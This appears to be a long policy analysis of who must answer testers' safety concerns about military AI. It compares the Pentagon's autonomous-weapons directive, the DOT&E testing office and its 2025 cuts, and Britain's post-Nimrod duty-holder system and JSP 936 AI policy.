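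There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over starting again. An update could help with recommendation software, because the current text already describes the functions involved and the difficulty is deciding when a person's approval counts as choosing the target. A complete rewrite might fix other problems, but programmes approved under the old terms would then have to work out whether their approvals still held.

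The Pentagon's plans make the question more pressing. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on how its forces decide what to attack, without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

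A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That could be true of current practice even if the chapter describes future practice. The doctrine doesn't repeal the directive, and a weapon that started attacks while a person watched would be autonomous under the 2023 definition, so it would need the senior review unless an exemption applied. It is less clear whether the review would cover software that sends orders to separate, conventional weapons. A programme office could argue that the software isn't a weapon and that none of the weapons chose its own target.

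### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across national security. No updated directive has turned up, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since the targeting doctrine was in force for about two months before the press found out. If the Pentagon issued an update on time, the defence committees should have received notice by early October.

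The White House memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep or abolish the senior review. It calls for both the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, and officials could cite either passage when they rewrite the directive. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could help a tester more than a change to the directive, if they covered weapons and specified how many trials without a failure are needed to show that a fault is gone.

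A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after an accident, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow from software recommendations. He also asked whether the Pentagon group developing autonomous weapons had staff working to reduce civilian harm, but he didn't ask what happens when testers object.

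The update would also have to fit a new organisation. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to Military Times, the department will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, and will use the results to decide which to expand.

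Testing in combat fits poorly with the 2023 directive, which requires approval before "fielding" and defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. Combat is plainly operational use, so a weapon covered by the senior review should need approval before its first battle. But a programme office that called the battle an experiment could find some support in the directive's wording. Although combat gives testers evidence that no range can supply, a fault such as a drone mistaking an airport's radar for a military one should be found before then.

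### The Senate's draft law

The Pentagon can rewrite or cancel its own directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the senior review into law, where only Congress could remove it. On 10 June 2026 the committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

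It would write the existing review into law and specify criteria for testing. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and are robust enough to minimise failures. Operators would need ways to supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. With those records, the tester of the radar-hunting drone could see what had changed after the developer's fix instead of inferring it from 20 dives.

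The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A programme office would find it harder to dismiss an objection based on one odd trial if three other programmes had recorded the same fault. The repository's usefulness to testers would depend on who could read it and whether testers could add entries without going through the programme office. The Arms Control Association's account doesn't cover either point, or any duty to answer a tester.

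Section 917 of the draft could also weaken the tester's position. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, says the section would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The command would know best how its troops use the weapons, but its testers would work for a commander whose job was to get those weapons into service. Their findings might reach DOT&E only after the command had formed its own view.

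These are proposals in a committee draft. In October 2026 the National Law Review described the section on the new command as a Senate-only provision that the final act might not include. On 30 November the Autonomous Warfare Command's planners still intended to consult Congress about its powers by the end of the year, according to Vincent. They added that the Secretary of Defense could delegate existing authority if Congress passed no legislation.

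### The legal review

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon covered by the directive needs a legal review, even if it is exempt from the senior review. The lawyers assess whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, rather than whether it works safely. A drone designed to attack only military radars could pass even if a software fault sometimes sent it towards an airport. Unreliability becomes a legal problem when it is so severe that users can't direct the weapon at lawful targets, and the lawyers need the tester's error rates to recognise such a case.

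Lawyers may have little time to ask for material missing from a weapon's file. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is enough to review a familiar gun with a good file, but it is short for a new classifier if the file leaves out a dispute about its errors.

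The same memo comes close to imposing a duty to answer, but this favours people requesting a weapon. Anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to the coordinating task force. If an approving office hasn't responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. ExecutiveGov mentions no matching requirement for an official who approves a system despite a tester's warning.

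## How independent is the Pentagon's weapons testing office?

The Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, can tell the Secretary of Defense and Congress that a weapon doesn't work without permission from anyone buying it. But it can't stop the purchase, nobody has to answer its findings, and the Secretary controls its staff and budget request. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30.

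### What the law gives the Director

Congress created the office in 1983, after the Senate backed the idea by 91 votes to 5. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace that vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The Director's powers come mainly from section 139 of title 10 of the US Code. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the section as amended in December 2025. The President appoints a civilian as Director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

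The testing office's Director may give views directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. In 1993 Congress removed an earlier guarantee of direct reporting, and it added this one a year later. The armed services must promptly give the Director the results of their operational tests. The Director can also send observers to tests and see any department record that the work requires. This access covers only the department's own records, so it may not include training data that a contractor kept and the Pentagon never bought.

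These protections work best when the office has a Senate-confirmed Director. The rule that Congress must be given reasons for removing a Director doesn't mention officials who fill the post temporarily. In May 2025 the office had only an acting Director, Raymond O'Toole. Hegseth replaced him with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, and did not need the Senate's consent. Quade was still only "performing the duties" of Director when he signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026.

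### What must happen before full production

An operational test of a major programme can't begin until the Director approves the test plan and its funding in writing. A programme is major if its research and development will cost more than $525 million in 2020 dollars or its procurement more than $3 billion, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). The Director can also designate a cheaper programme as major, which matters for AI because software that picks targets may cost far less than an aircraft.

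The office approved 24 test strategies and master plans and refused one in the 2024 financial year, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. So few refusals might mean that the office approves almost anything, or that the services fix weak plans before the office decides. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, supports the second explanation in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), where he describes master plans going through many rounds of revision.

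The law also limits the contractor's influence. Its employees can take part in the operational test only in roles they would also have in combat, and a company that helped to develop the weapon can't help to set the criteria for judging it. A computer simulation alone doesn't count as an operational test. But the programme's own budget pays for the testing, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want fewer trials.

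After the test, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and the defence committees in Congress receive the same report, so nobody in the Pentagon can soften the version that Congress reads. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, full-rate production can't begin until the committees have the report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. If the Director found that the counter-drone gun from the earlier sections fired at friendly helicopters, the Pentagon could still order 500 of them once the committees had the report.

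The Pentagon can also use a weapon before the report on it is ready. In early 2024, DOT&E finished the report that informed the decision on full-rate production of the F-35 fighter, which had already been in service for years. When the Pentagon fields a major weapon early, the Director must report "as soon as practicable" after that decision, so troops may already be exposed to a danger when Congress learns of it.

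A separate 1986 law, passed after a dispute over the Bradley armoured vehicle, requires live-fire tests before full production. Testers load a vehicle with its normal fuel and ammunition, then fire at it with the munitions an enemy would probably use. They also fire new missiles at realistic targets to see how much damage the missiles do. The Secretary may waive the full tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain what will replace them. The President can suspend the law during war or mobilisation.

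DOT&E monitors live-fire testing, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report the results to Congress. The live-fire law is also of limited use against AI hazards, because it covers whether a vehicle protects its crew and whether a missile destroys what it hits, not whether software chose the right target. Its survivability tests apply to systems with features that protect their users and to any others the Secretary adds, so an uncrewed drone may be exempt from them.

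### Does anyone have to answer the Director?

The Secretary doesn't have to respond to the Director's report on a weapon, which goes to Congress with "such comments as the Secretary may wish to make". The programme manager doesn't have to respond to the Director's concerns either. Section 139 requires the Director to make sure that safety concerns from operational tests of major programmes reach the manager in time "for consideration" in decisions about the weapon. A manager who considered the concern about the helicopters and did nothing would have complied.

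The rule for the annual report comes closer to a duty to answer. The Director must ask the heads of the armed services for comments and print them in an appendix. If a service misses the deadline, the Director can publish without its comments but must note that they are missing, so a refusal to reply is at least visible. But the comments cover the report as a whole, so a service could comment without addressing the Director's concerns about a particular weapon.

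Congress could apply the same rule to reports on individual weapons. The Secretary would have to answer each serious safety finding, or the Director would record that the Secretary had not answered. This would add little paperwork because the office writes few such reports. It published 47 reports of all kinds in 2024.

The Director's influence depends heavily on whether Congress and the press take an interest. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because they know it will tell Congress if they don't.

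### What changed in May 2025

Hegseth set out his plan in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May. He told the office to drop everything the law didn't require and keep 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Contractor support was to end within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

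GAO published its audit of the results on 30 June 2026. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. By then, the cyber unit had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare unit had 5 of its original 19.

Many other accounts start from 94 people, the number of staff in post (82 civilians and 12 military) according to a defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones. This difference is why some accounts describe a cut of about half and others a cut of about three-quarters. Counts of filled civilian posts also differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 106 rather than 82.

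Civil service pay could not account for most of the projected saving. Even if each of the 96 lost posts cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save only $24 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the office spent much of its money on contracts with research organisations, companies and universities, and that between 100 and 200 contract staff were to be cut. One contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When its work stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

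The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. Lower-grade staff took over the deputies' jobs while still overseeing individual programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren and Norcross quote GAO's finding that the senior posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. This matters because a general may speak directly with someone of similar rank but leave a more junior official to raise concerns in writing.

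The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E itself had decided that still others no longer needed oversight.

The office's coverage of fast-track programmes was especially thin. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for prototypes and rapid fielding, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. It is unclear how much of the gap the cuts caused, because the law doesn't explicitly put such programmes under the office and there is no comparable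 count from before May 2025.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

GAO found a risk of faulty weapons reaching troops but no confirmed case. Its evidence on this point came largely from DOT&E staff, who have an interest in a bigger office but also know best what they have stopped checking. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a fault that nobody looked for would not appear in the office's files.

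### Would the services' own testers catch the danger?

The Pentagon argues that DOT&E duplicated work the armed services already do. A former senior defence official made a similar argument in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The services run the tests and write the first evaluations, and DOT&E reviews their plans and adds a second opinion. The official therefore thought the staff cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, and would be more worried by a change in testing standards.

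Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who valued the office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was also "burdensome" and that scaling it back "might make some sense". The office's work had expanded over the years, and Zacharias agreed that it did many things the law didn't mention. But one of his examples was finding new ways to test, which AI needs and which he said the services lacked the people to do.

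The duplication argument is strongest for routine tests, where two competent teams would reach the same answer. It is weaker when a service badly wants a weapon, because its testers and buyers work for the same leaders. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test centre would have enough influence to get problems fixed. Some tests may also be too big for one service. One of Military Times' sources gave the example of an attack by hundreds of warheads, with decoys and cyber attacks.

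That example concerned Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, which may have contributed to the cuts. Several anonymous sources told Military Times that O'Toole's decision to put Golden Dome on the oversight list was the final provocation for senior leaders. One said the office had heard that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Hegseth's memo doesn't mention Golden Dome, and sources close to the office may have their own grievances. If the account is right, it shows a weakness in the statute, which lets a Director choose to examine a politically important programme but also lets the Secretary respond by shrinking the office.

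The former official's reassurance is also less convincing now, because it assumed that testing standards would stay the same, and Congress changed them for some programmes seven months later. Warren and Norcross wrote about the services reducing their own testing capabilities, which would weaken the other half of the official's argument.

### New software can skip the main operational test

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an alternative testing route for programmes the Secretary designates and for new software programmes with their associated hardware. The provision, section 218 of the defence authorization act for 2026, appears in the notes to PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. Programmes on this route are exempt from the initial operational test that major weapons otherwise need before full production. The testing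 office's Director also may not require them to get a test plan approved.

Much military AI could qualify for the route. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, software programmes have access to it but are not guaranteed it. However, the act's definition appears to include all software programmes that started on or after 18 December 2025. The Secretary had until mid-June 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

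Suppose a team starts work in 2026 on software that finds missile launchers in drone footage, and its test strategy includes no footage of wet roads. If the programme counted as major under the older rules, the Director could refuse to approve the plan until the team added some. Under the new route, the Director can report the omission, but the team can continue testing without the footage.

In return, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to raw test data throughout the life of any programme it has placed under its oversight. For software, this is better in some ways than one large test before full production, which reveals little about a model that developers retrain every month. A tester who sees the data continuously could notice when an update makes the model worse. But watching data from dozens of changing programmes takes many skilled people, and Congress created this job seven months after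 Hegseth cut the staff who would do it.

DOT&E has done a good deal of public work on how to test AI. It produced the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI. It also sponsored the research on testing systems that change over time in Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The reorganisation abolished the office's unit for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose acting head was one of the research's sponsors.

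Neither the manual nor the research project evaluates a particular weapon. Outsiders who want to know how an AI-enabled system performed in operational tests would normally start with DOT&E's annual reports, which have become much harder to get.

### The public reports and the 2027 budget

By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed public access to the unclassified annual reports on its website. Military Times reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports.

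The concern is reasonable, because facts that are harmless on their own can be revealing together, and AI makes it easy to combine thousands of them. But it is a better reason to edit future reports than to hide old ones, which any serious adversary has had years to download. Hiding them most hurts outside experts, journalists, soldiers' families, and engineers on other programmes who have no access card and might have recognised a reported fault in their own system.

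Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and needs no distribution controls, but the section doesn't mention a website. Military Times refers to a legal duty to publish the reports online, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to see them. In their letter of 12 August 2026, they asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain by 26 August what analysis the removal was based on. They also asked whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from the oversight list.

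Congress has tried to protect the office's funding. Since December 2025, section 139 has required the Secretary to request "sufficient" money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties and to pay for help from federally backed research centres. The Pentagon's 2027 request still includes the two-thirds cut mentioned earlier, within a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion. The law doesn't define "sufficient", so the Secretary could argue that a smaller office needs less.

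Congress also asked the office to explain, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law passing, how the reorganisation had affected testing. GAO found that the office hadn't done so by May 2026. The House's draft defence bill for 2027 has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, and the Senate's has one on the alternative testing route, according to the bills' contents lists on Bill Sponsor.

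## Who must answer safety concerns about AI in British defence?

British defence makes named senior people personally responsible for risk to life. It adopted this arrangement after the loss of an RAF aircraft and its crew in 2006. The Ministry of Defence has since appointed senior officers for AI and sends the most serious AI risks to the top of the department. A specialist who thinks a project has underrated a danger can usually find out who is responsible for it, but none of these people has to reply.

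### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled in flight over Helmand in Afghanistan when two warnings came on almost together, one of them for fire. The crew sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry that followed, explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had caught fire on a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. Fuel could have touched pipes at 400 degrees at any time since the design work and modifications of the 1960s.

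The Nimrod's safety case should have exposed the fault. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up the first two phases and the ministry's own Nimrod project team drew up the third, according to Parallel Project Training's summary of the inquiry's findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The inquiry thought that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

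The project team gave the work to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. It signed off BAE Systems' reports without reading them carefully and graded the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable". As Parallel Project Training also records, the team did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so the Nimrod had an outside adviser but no properly appointed auditor. An auditor's job is to check the argument as a whole, which an adviser may never be asked to do.

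The project team was also the wrong body to make the appointment. It was supposed to choose the person who would audit its own safety case, so it could weaken the check by handling the appointment badly. Anyone who later opened the signed file would have seen that two respected companies were involved, and could easily have assumed that one had checked the other's work.

### What the review said about independence

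Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) made 84 recommendations. One of its four principles was independence, which he wanted in safety policy-setting, regulation, auditing and enforcement. He quoted the civil aviation regulator's legal adviser, who thought regulation had to be truly independent of operation.

The ministry's reorganisation was part of the reason. A chapter of the review on the website of UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, describes a shift between 2000 and 2006 from organising people by function to organising them by project. An engineer in a functional organisation typically reports to a more senior engineer, whereas in a project organisation the engineer's boss may be a project leader with a budget to protect. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that to get ahead, people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their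 budgets.

Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions. He said he was a great believer in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", and wanted people to keep asking "Can you prove it?" This is good advice for evaluators, but it works only if someone has to answer their questions.

The inquiry had little formal independence. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, sat in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. He nevertheless thought its conclusions, and its willingness to name the incompetent, left no doubt about its independence. It probably helped that the man in charge came from outside the ministry and that the report was going to Parliament.

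### Duty holders and regulators

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). AviationNews.eu reported that the two main ones were to create a new regulator and to make personal responsibility for the safety of military flying clearer.

Duty holders at three levels took on personal responsibility. A delivery duty holder, often a station commander, is accountable for flying at the station. The next level up is an operating duty holder, and the top level is the senior duty holder, who is the head of the Navy, Army or RAF. A duty holder who can't reduce a risk enough with the people and money available is supposed to refer it to the next level. The head of the service can then find the money, restrict the flying or take the matter to ministers.

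The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, started work on 1 April 2010. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's buying organisation, describes the regulator's job as independent regulation, assurance and oversight of defence aviation. The regulator is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers activities on land and at sea. The Defence Safety Authority is separate from the people who buy and operate equipment, but it is still part of the ministry.

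One of the four rejected recommendations would have given the aviation regulator the job of releasing aircraft types to service. Rejecting it left that decision with the armed services, so the regulator's approval was not the one that put an aircraft into service. There was a case for the rejection, because the regulator would later have had to audit its own decisions.

The MAA External Audit Panel then audited the reforms and found that duty holders understood the idea of risk to life, which appeared to be embedded at their level. The division of responsibilities between duty holders and the organisations that support them was less clear, and the regulator accepted that it had more to do there. This matters for AI because many evaluators work in supporting organisations, such as the buying organisation or the defence laboratory, and may never meet the duty holder. The reforms also did not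 prevent the later trouble with the Ajax armoured vehicle.

### What the AI policy requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, sets rules for AI across the department. The current version dates from November 2024, and the ministry must review it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 to help practitioners apply JSP 936.

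JSP 936 covers far more than the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images and to tools that help commanders choose a course of action. The program described in an earlier section, which found suspected missile launchers in drone footage, could fall outside the American review, but the British policy would cover it.

A British tester can also cite more written requirements. Projects must analyse the hazards that AI introduces and test the AI both within its intended conditions and at their edges. After retraining, they must check the model's old behaviour as well as the new. They must keep training, test and verification data separate, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. That team doesn't have to come from another organisation.

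A project that can't meet one of these requirements may depart from it if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. If a tester proves that a project hasn't met a requirement, the project may therefore respond with a plan to meet it later.

Independent assurance has even weaker backing. Under the policy, large projects and those with significant ethical risk "should" have an ethics manager and an independent means of checking the ethics work. The policy uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. The ethics manager can also hold another job, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough. The policy does not settle who appoints or pays the independent checker, and the appointment of such a checker was one of the things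 that went wrong on the Nimrod.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from the developers to an operational command, the command's senior officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. This handover is a useful time for an evaluator to raise concerns, because the officer is newly taking on the risk and has a reason to ask what is wrong with the system.

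### How a risk rating decides who hears about a dispute

The Ministry of Defence policy requires an overall ethical risk rating for each use of AI, based on impact and likelihood. Physical harm counts as an ethical risk here, so the rating covers much of what an American programme would call safety. The rating determines who approves the project:

| Rating | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers "by exception" |
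| Major | Department-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry running the project, which can delegate the decision |

AI that helps to apply force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. These cases go to the ministry's AI policy unit when the risk is high enough that the department's most senior leaders are responsible for it. The public text doesn't define the exception under which a case goes to ministers. The framework for assessing risks is in Part 2 of the policy, which was not public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of an AI ethics tool developed with the defence laboratory.

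The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". But evaluators often object because a safeguard does not work as intended.

Suppose the launcher-finding program gives an officer 60 sites to check in an hour, and three of them are wrong. The project team assumes that officers catch nine errors in ten, so three wrong sites would get through in every ten lists, and it rates the risk as moderate. The tester has timed officers working at a minute per site and found that they catch one error in three. At that rate, 20 wrong sites get through in every ten lists, and the tester thinks the risk is severe.

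The Army can approve the programme itself if the team's rating stands, but the decision goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary if the tester's rating stands. The team can point out that the officer's check is a safeguard and that the policy rates risk with safeguards working. The tester can reply that projects must show they meet their performance targets, with confidence that matches the risk of failure, and that nobody has demonstrated the nine-in-ten figure.

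The tester has the better argument, since otherwise any project could lower its rating by assuming a more attentive officer. But the policy doesn't name the person who sets the rating and has no procedure for settling a disagreement about it. The American system has much the same gap.

The policy is firmer about serious harm. If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, development or deployment "must be halted in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. MIL-STD-882, by comparison, lets an official accept even a high risk. But the British rule does not specify who must order the halt. The tester and the project team could also accept the rule and still disagree about whether two wrong sites per list are outside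 acceptable bounds.

### Where a specialist who disagrees can go

Two passages in JSP 936 deal with raising concerns. One requires defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank "feel safe to discuss potential issues" with an AI system. The other points to a separate internal policy, whose name is omitted from the public version, that may be relevant to reporting ethical concerns. It also requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect people's well-being.

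Other rules require projects to tell the risk owner about known vulnerabilities and about failure modes that they could not design out. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions on risk. A risk owner could comply with all of these rules by filing the tester's letter and recording that the evidence was adequate, without explaining why the tester was wrong.

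Britain has an advantage over the United States in who carries the risk. An American official signs to accept a particular hazard, and for the more serious hazards that official works in acquisition. A British duty holder is responsible for the activity for as long as it continues, and after an accident would have to explain to an inquiry why a written warning had gone unanswered. This gives the duty holder a strong personal reason to reply to a tester. But neither country requires a reply, so getting one in Britain depends on the warning reaching the duty holder and on the duty holder being prudent.

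AI also makes it less clear whom to write to. According to the Ministry of Defence, responsibility for an AI system's behaviour is shared among the people who chose the data, built the model, approved it and use it, rather than resting solely with its operator or duty holder. That is fair, because a station commander can't answer for training images that a contractor labelled three years earlier. But Haddon-Cave complained that so many people had a part in safety under the old Nimrod arrangements that it was hard to tell who was accountable. A tester worried about the launcher-finding program could write to the project's senior owner, the risk owner, the duty holder, the ethics manager or the Responsible AI Senior Officer, and each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with it.

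The ministry could fix this in the review due by November. It could require a risk owner who rejects a specialist's rating to give written reasons and send both ratings to whoever would have to approve the project under the higher rating. To keep minor disputes from reaching the top of the department, the rule could apply only when the specialist rates the risk as major or above.

### How the policy works in practice

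Most of the public evidence comes from the Ministry of Defence itself. Its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first annual statements from the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed one, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the Defence Safety Authority. The report describes the work as "at a formative stage". Every statement mentioned the need for skilled people, and the report calls their shortage the biggest challenge.

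It also states that these senior officers make sure processes and escalation routes exist, but don't test or certify AI and aren't responsible for assuring individual systems. Most risks stay at local level, and a project's senior owner escalates the more significant ones. An evaluator's concern would therefore normally reach a senior officer through the project's owner, who is responsible for delivering the project and has the most to lose from passing the concern on.

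Some parts of British defence have a better route for raising concerns. The Ministry of Defence says it has had early success with working-level Responsible AI Officers, who report incidents and have a clear line to the senior officer. It compares them to military safety programmes. If every large project had one, a tester could take a concern past the project's owner without going outside the chain of command. The ministry also promises to reinforce its escalation routes so that staff can raise concerns with confidence, but it doesn't promise that anyone will answer those concerns.

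The report contains little evidence about whether the system stops dangerous projects. It doesn't state how many risks were escalated, systems halted or ratings disputed, and it refers to recommendations that the published version doesn't list. Its judgement that governance matches the level of AI activity is based on statements by the organisations concerned. These may well be honest, but the Nimrod team would presumably have reported that it had a safety case and an independent adviser too.

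Outside assessments are more cautious. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the policy, including how to judge whether the evidence is adequate. They concluded that the policy provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. Their findings come from a close reading of the policy, so they show where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the policy's duty to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate" has yet to be put into concrete terms. Without an agreed rate, a tester who thinks a model needs checking every week has no rule to cite against a project that checks it once a year.

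The ministry takes outside advice from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes critics from universities and civil society and had met ten times by October 2025. The panel reviews draft policies and real cases. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were to brief it on how they were applying JSP 936. They also record a warning that responsible AI "is not free" and needs money for training and technical assurance. The panel can challenge the ministry's general approach, but it only advises, and a tester who has lost an argument over a rating cannot appeal to it.

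Pressure to adopt AI faster is growing. On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary and the ministry's senior leaders wrote to defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). A programme can be both fast and safe, and delays can also lead to deaths. But staff notice what their leaders ask about. A junior RAF officer told the Nimrod inquiry that everyone takes an interest in safety when a three-star officer does.

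### NATO's review board

Britain supports NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. According to the Ministry of Defence policy of 2024, the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and good practice for managing risk, which Britain would use in later versions of JSP 936. The policy does not describe any power for the board to approve or stop a member's weapon, or to hear a complaint from one of that member's testers. A common standard could still help British evaluators, because they could cite a test that allies had agreed on rather than rely on their own judgement.

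## Who checks commercial AI models that the military uses?

The rules described so far assume that a programme office controls the system it is buying. The office has much less control over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train mainly for civilian customers. A company's evaluators know the model, and military testers know how their forces will use it. No general rule gives either group a say in the other's decisions or requires either to answer the other's concerns.

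### A warning in each direction

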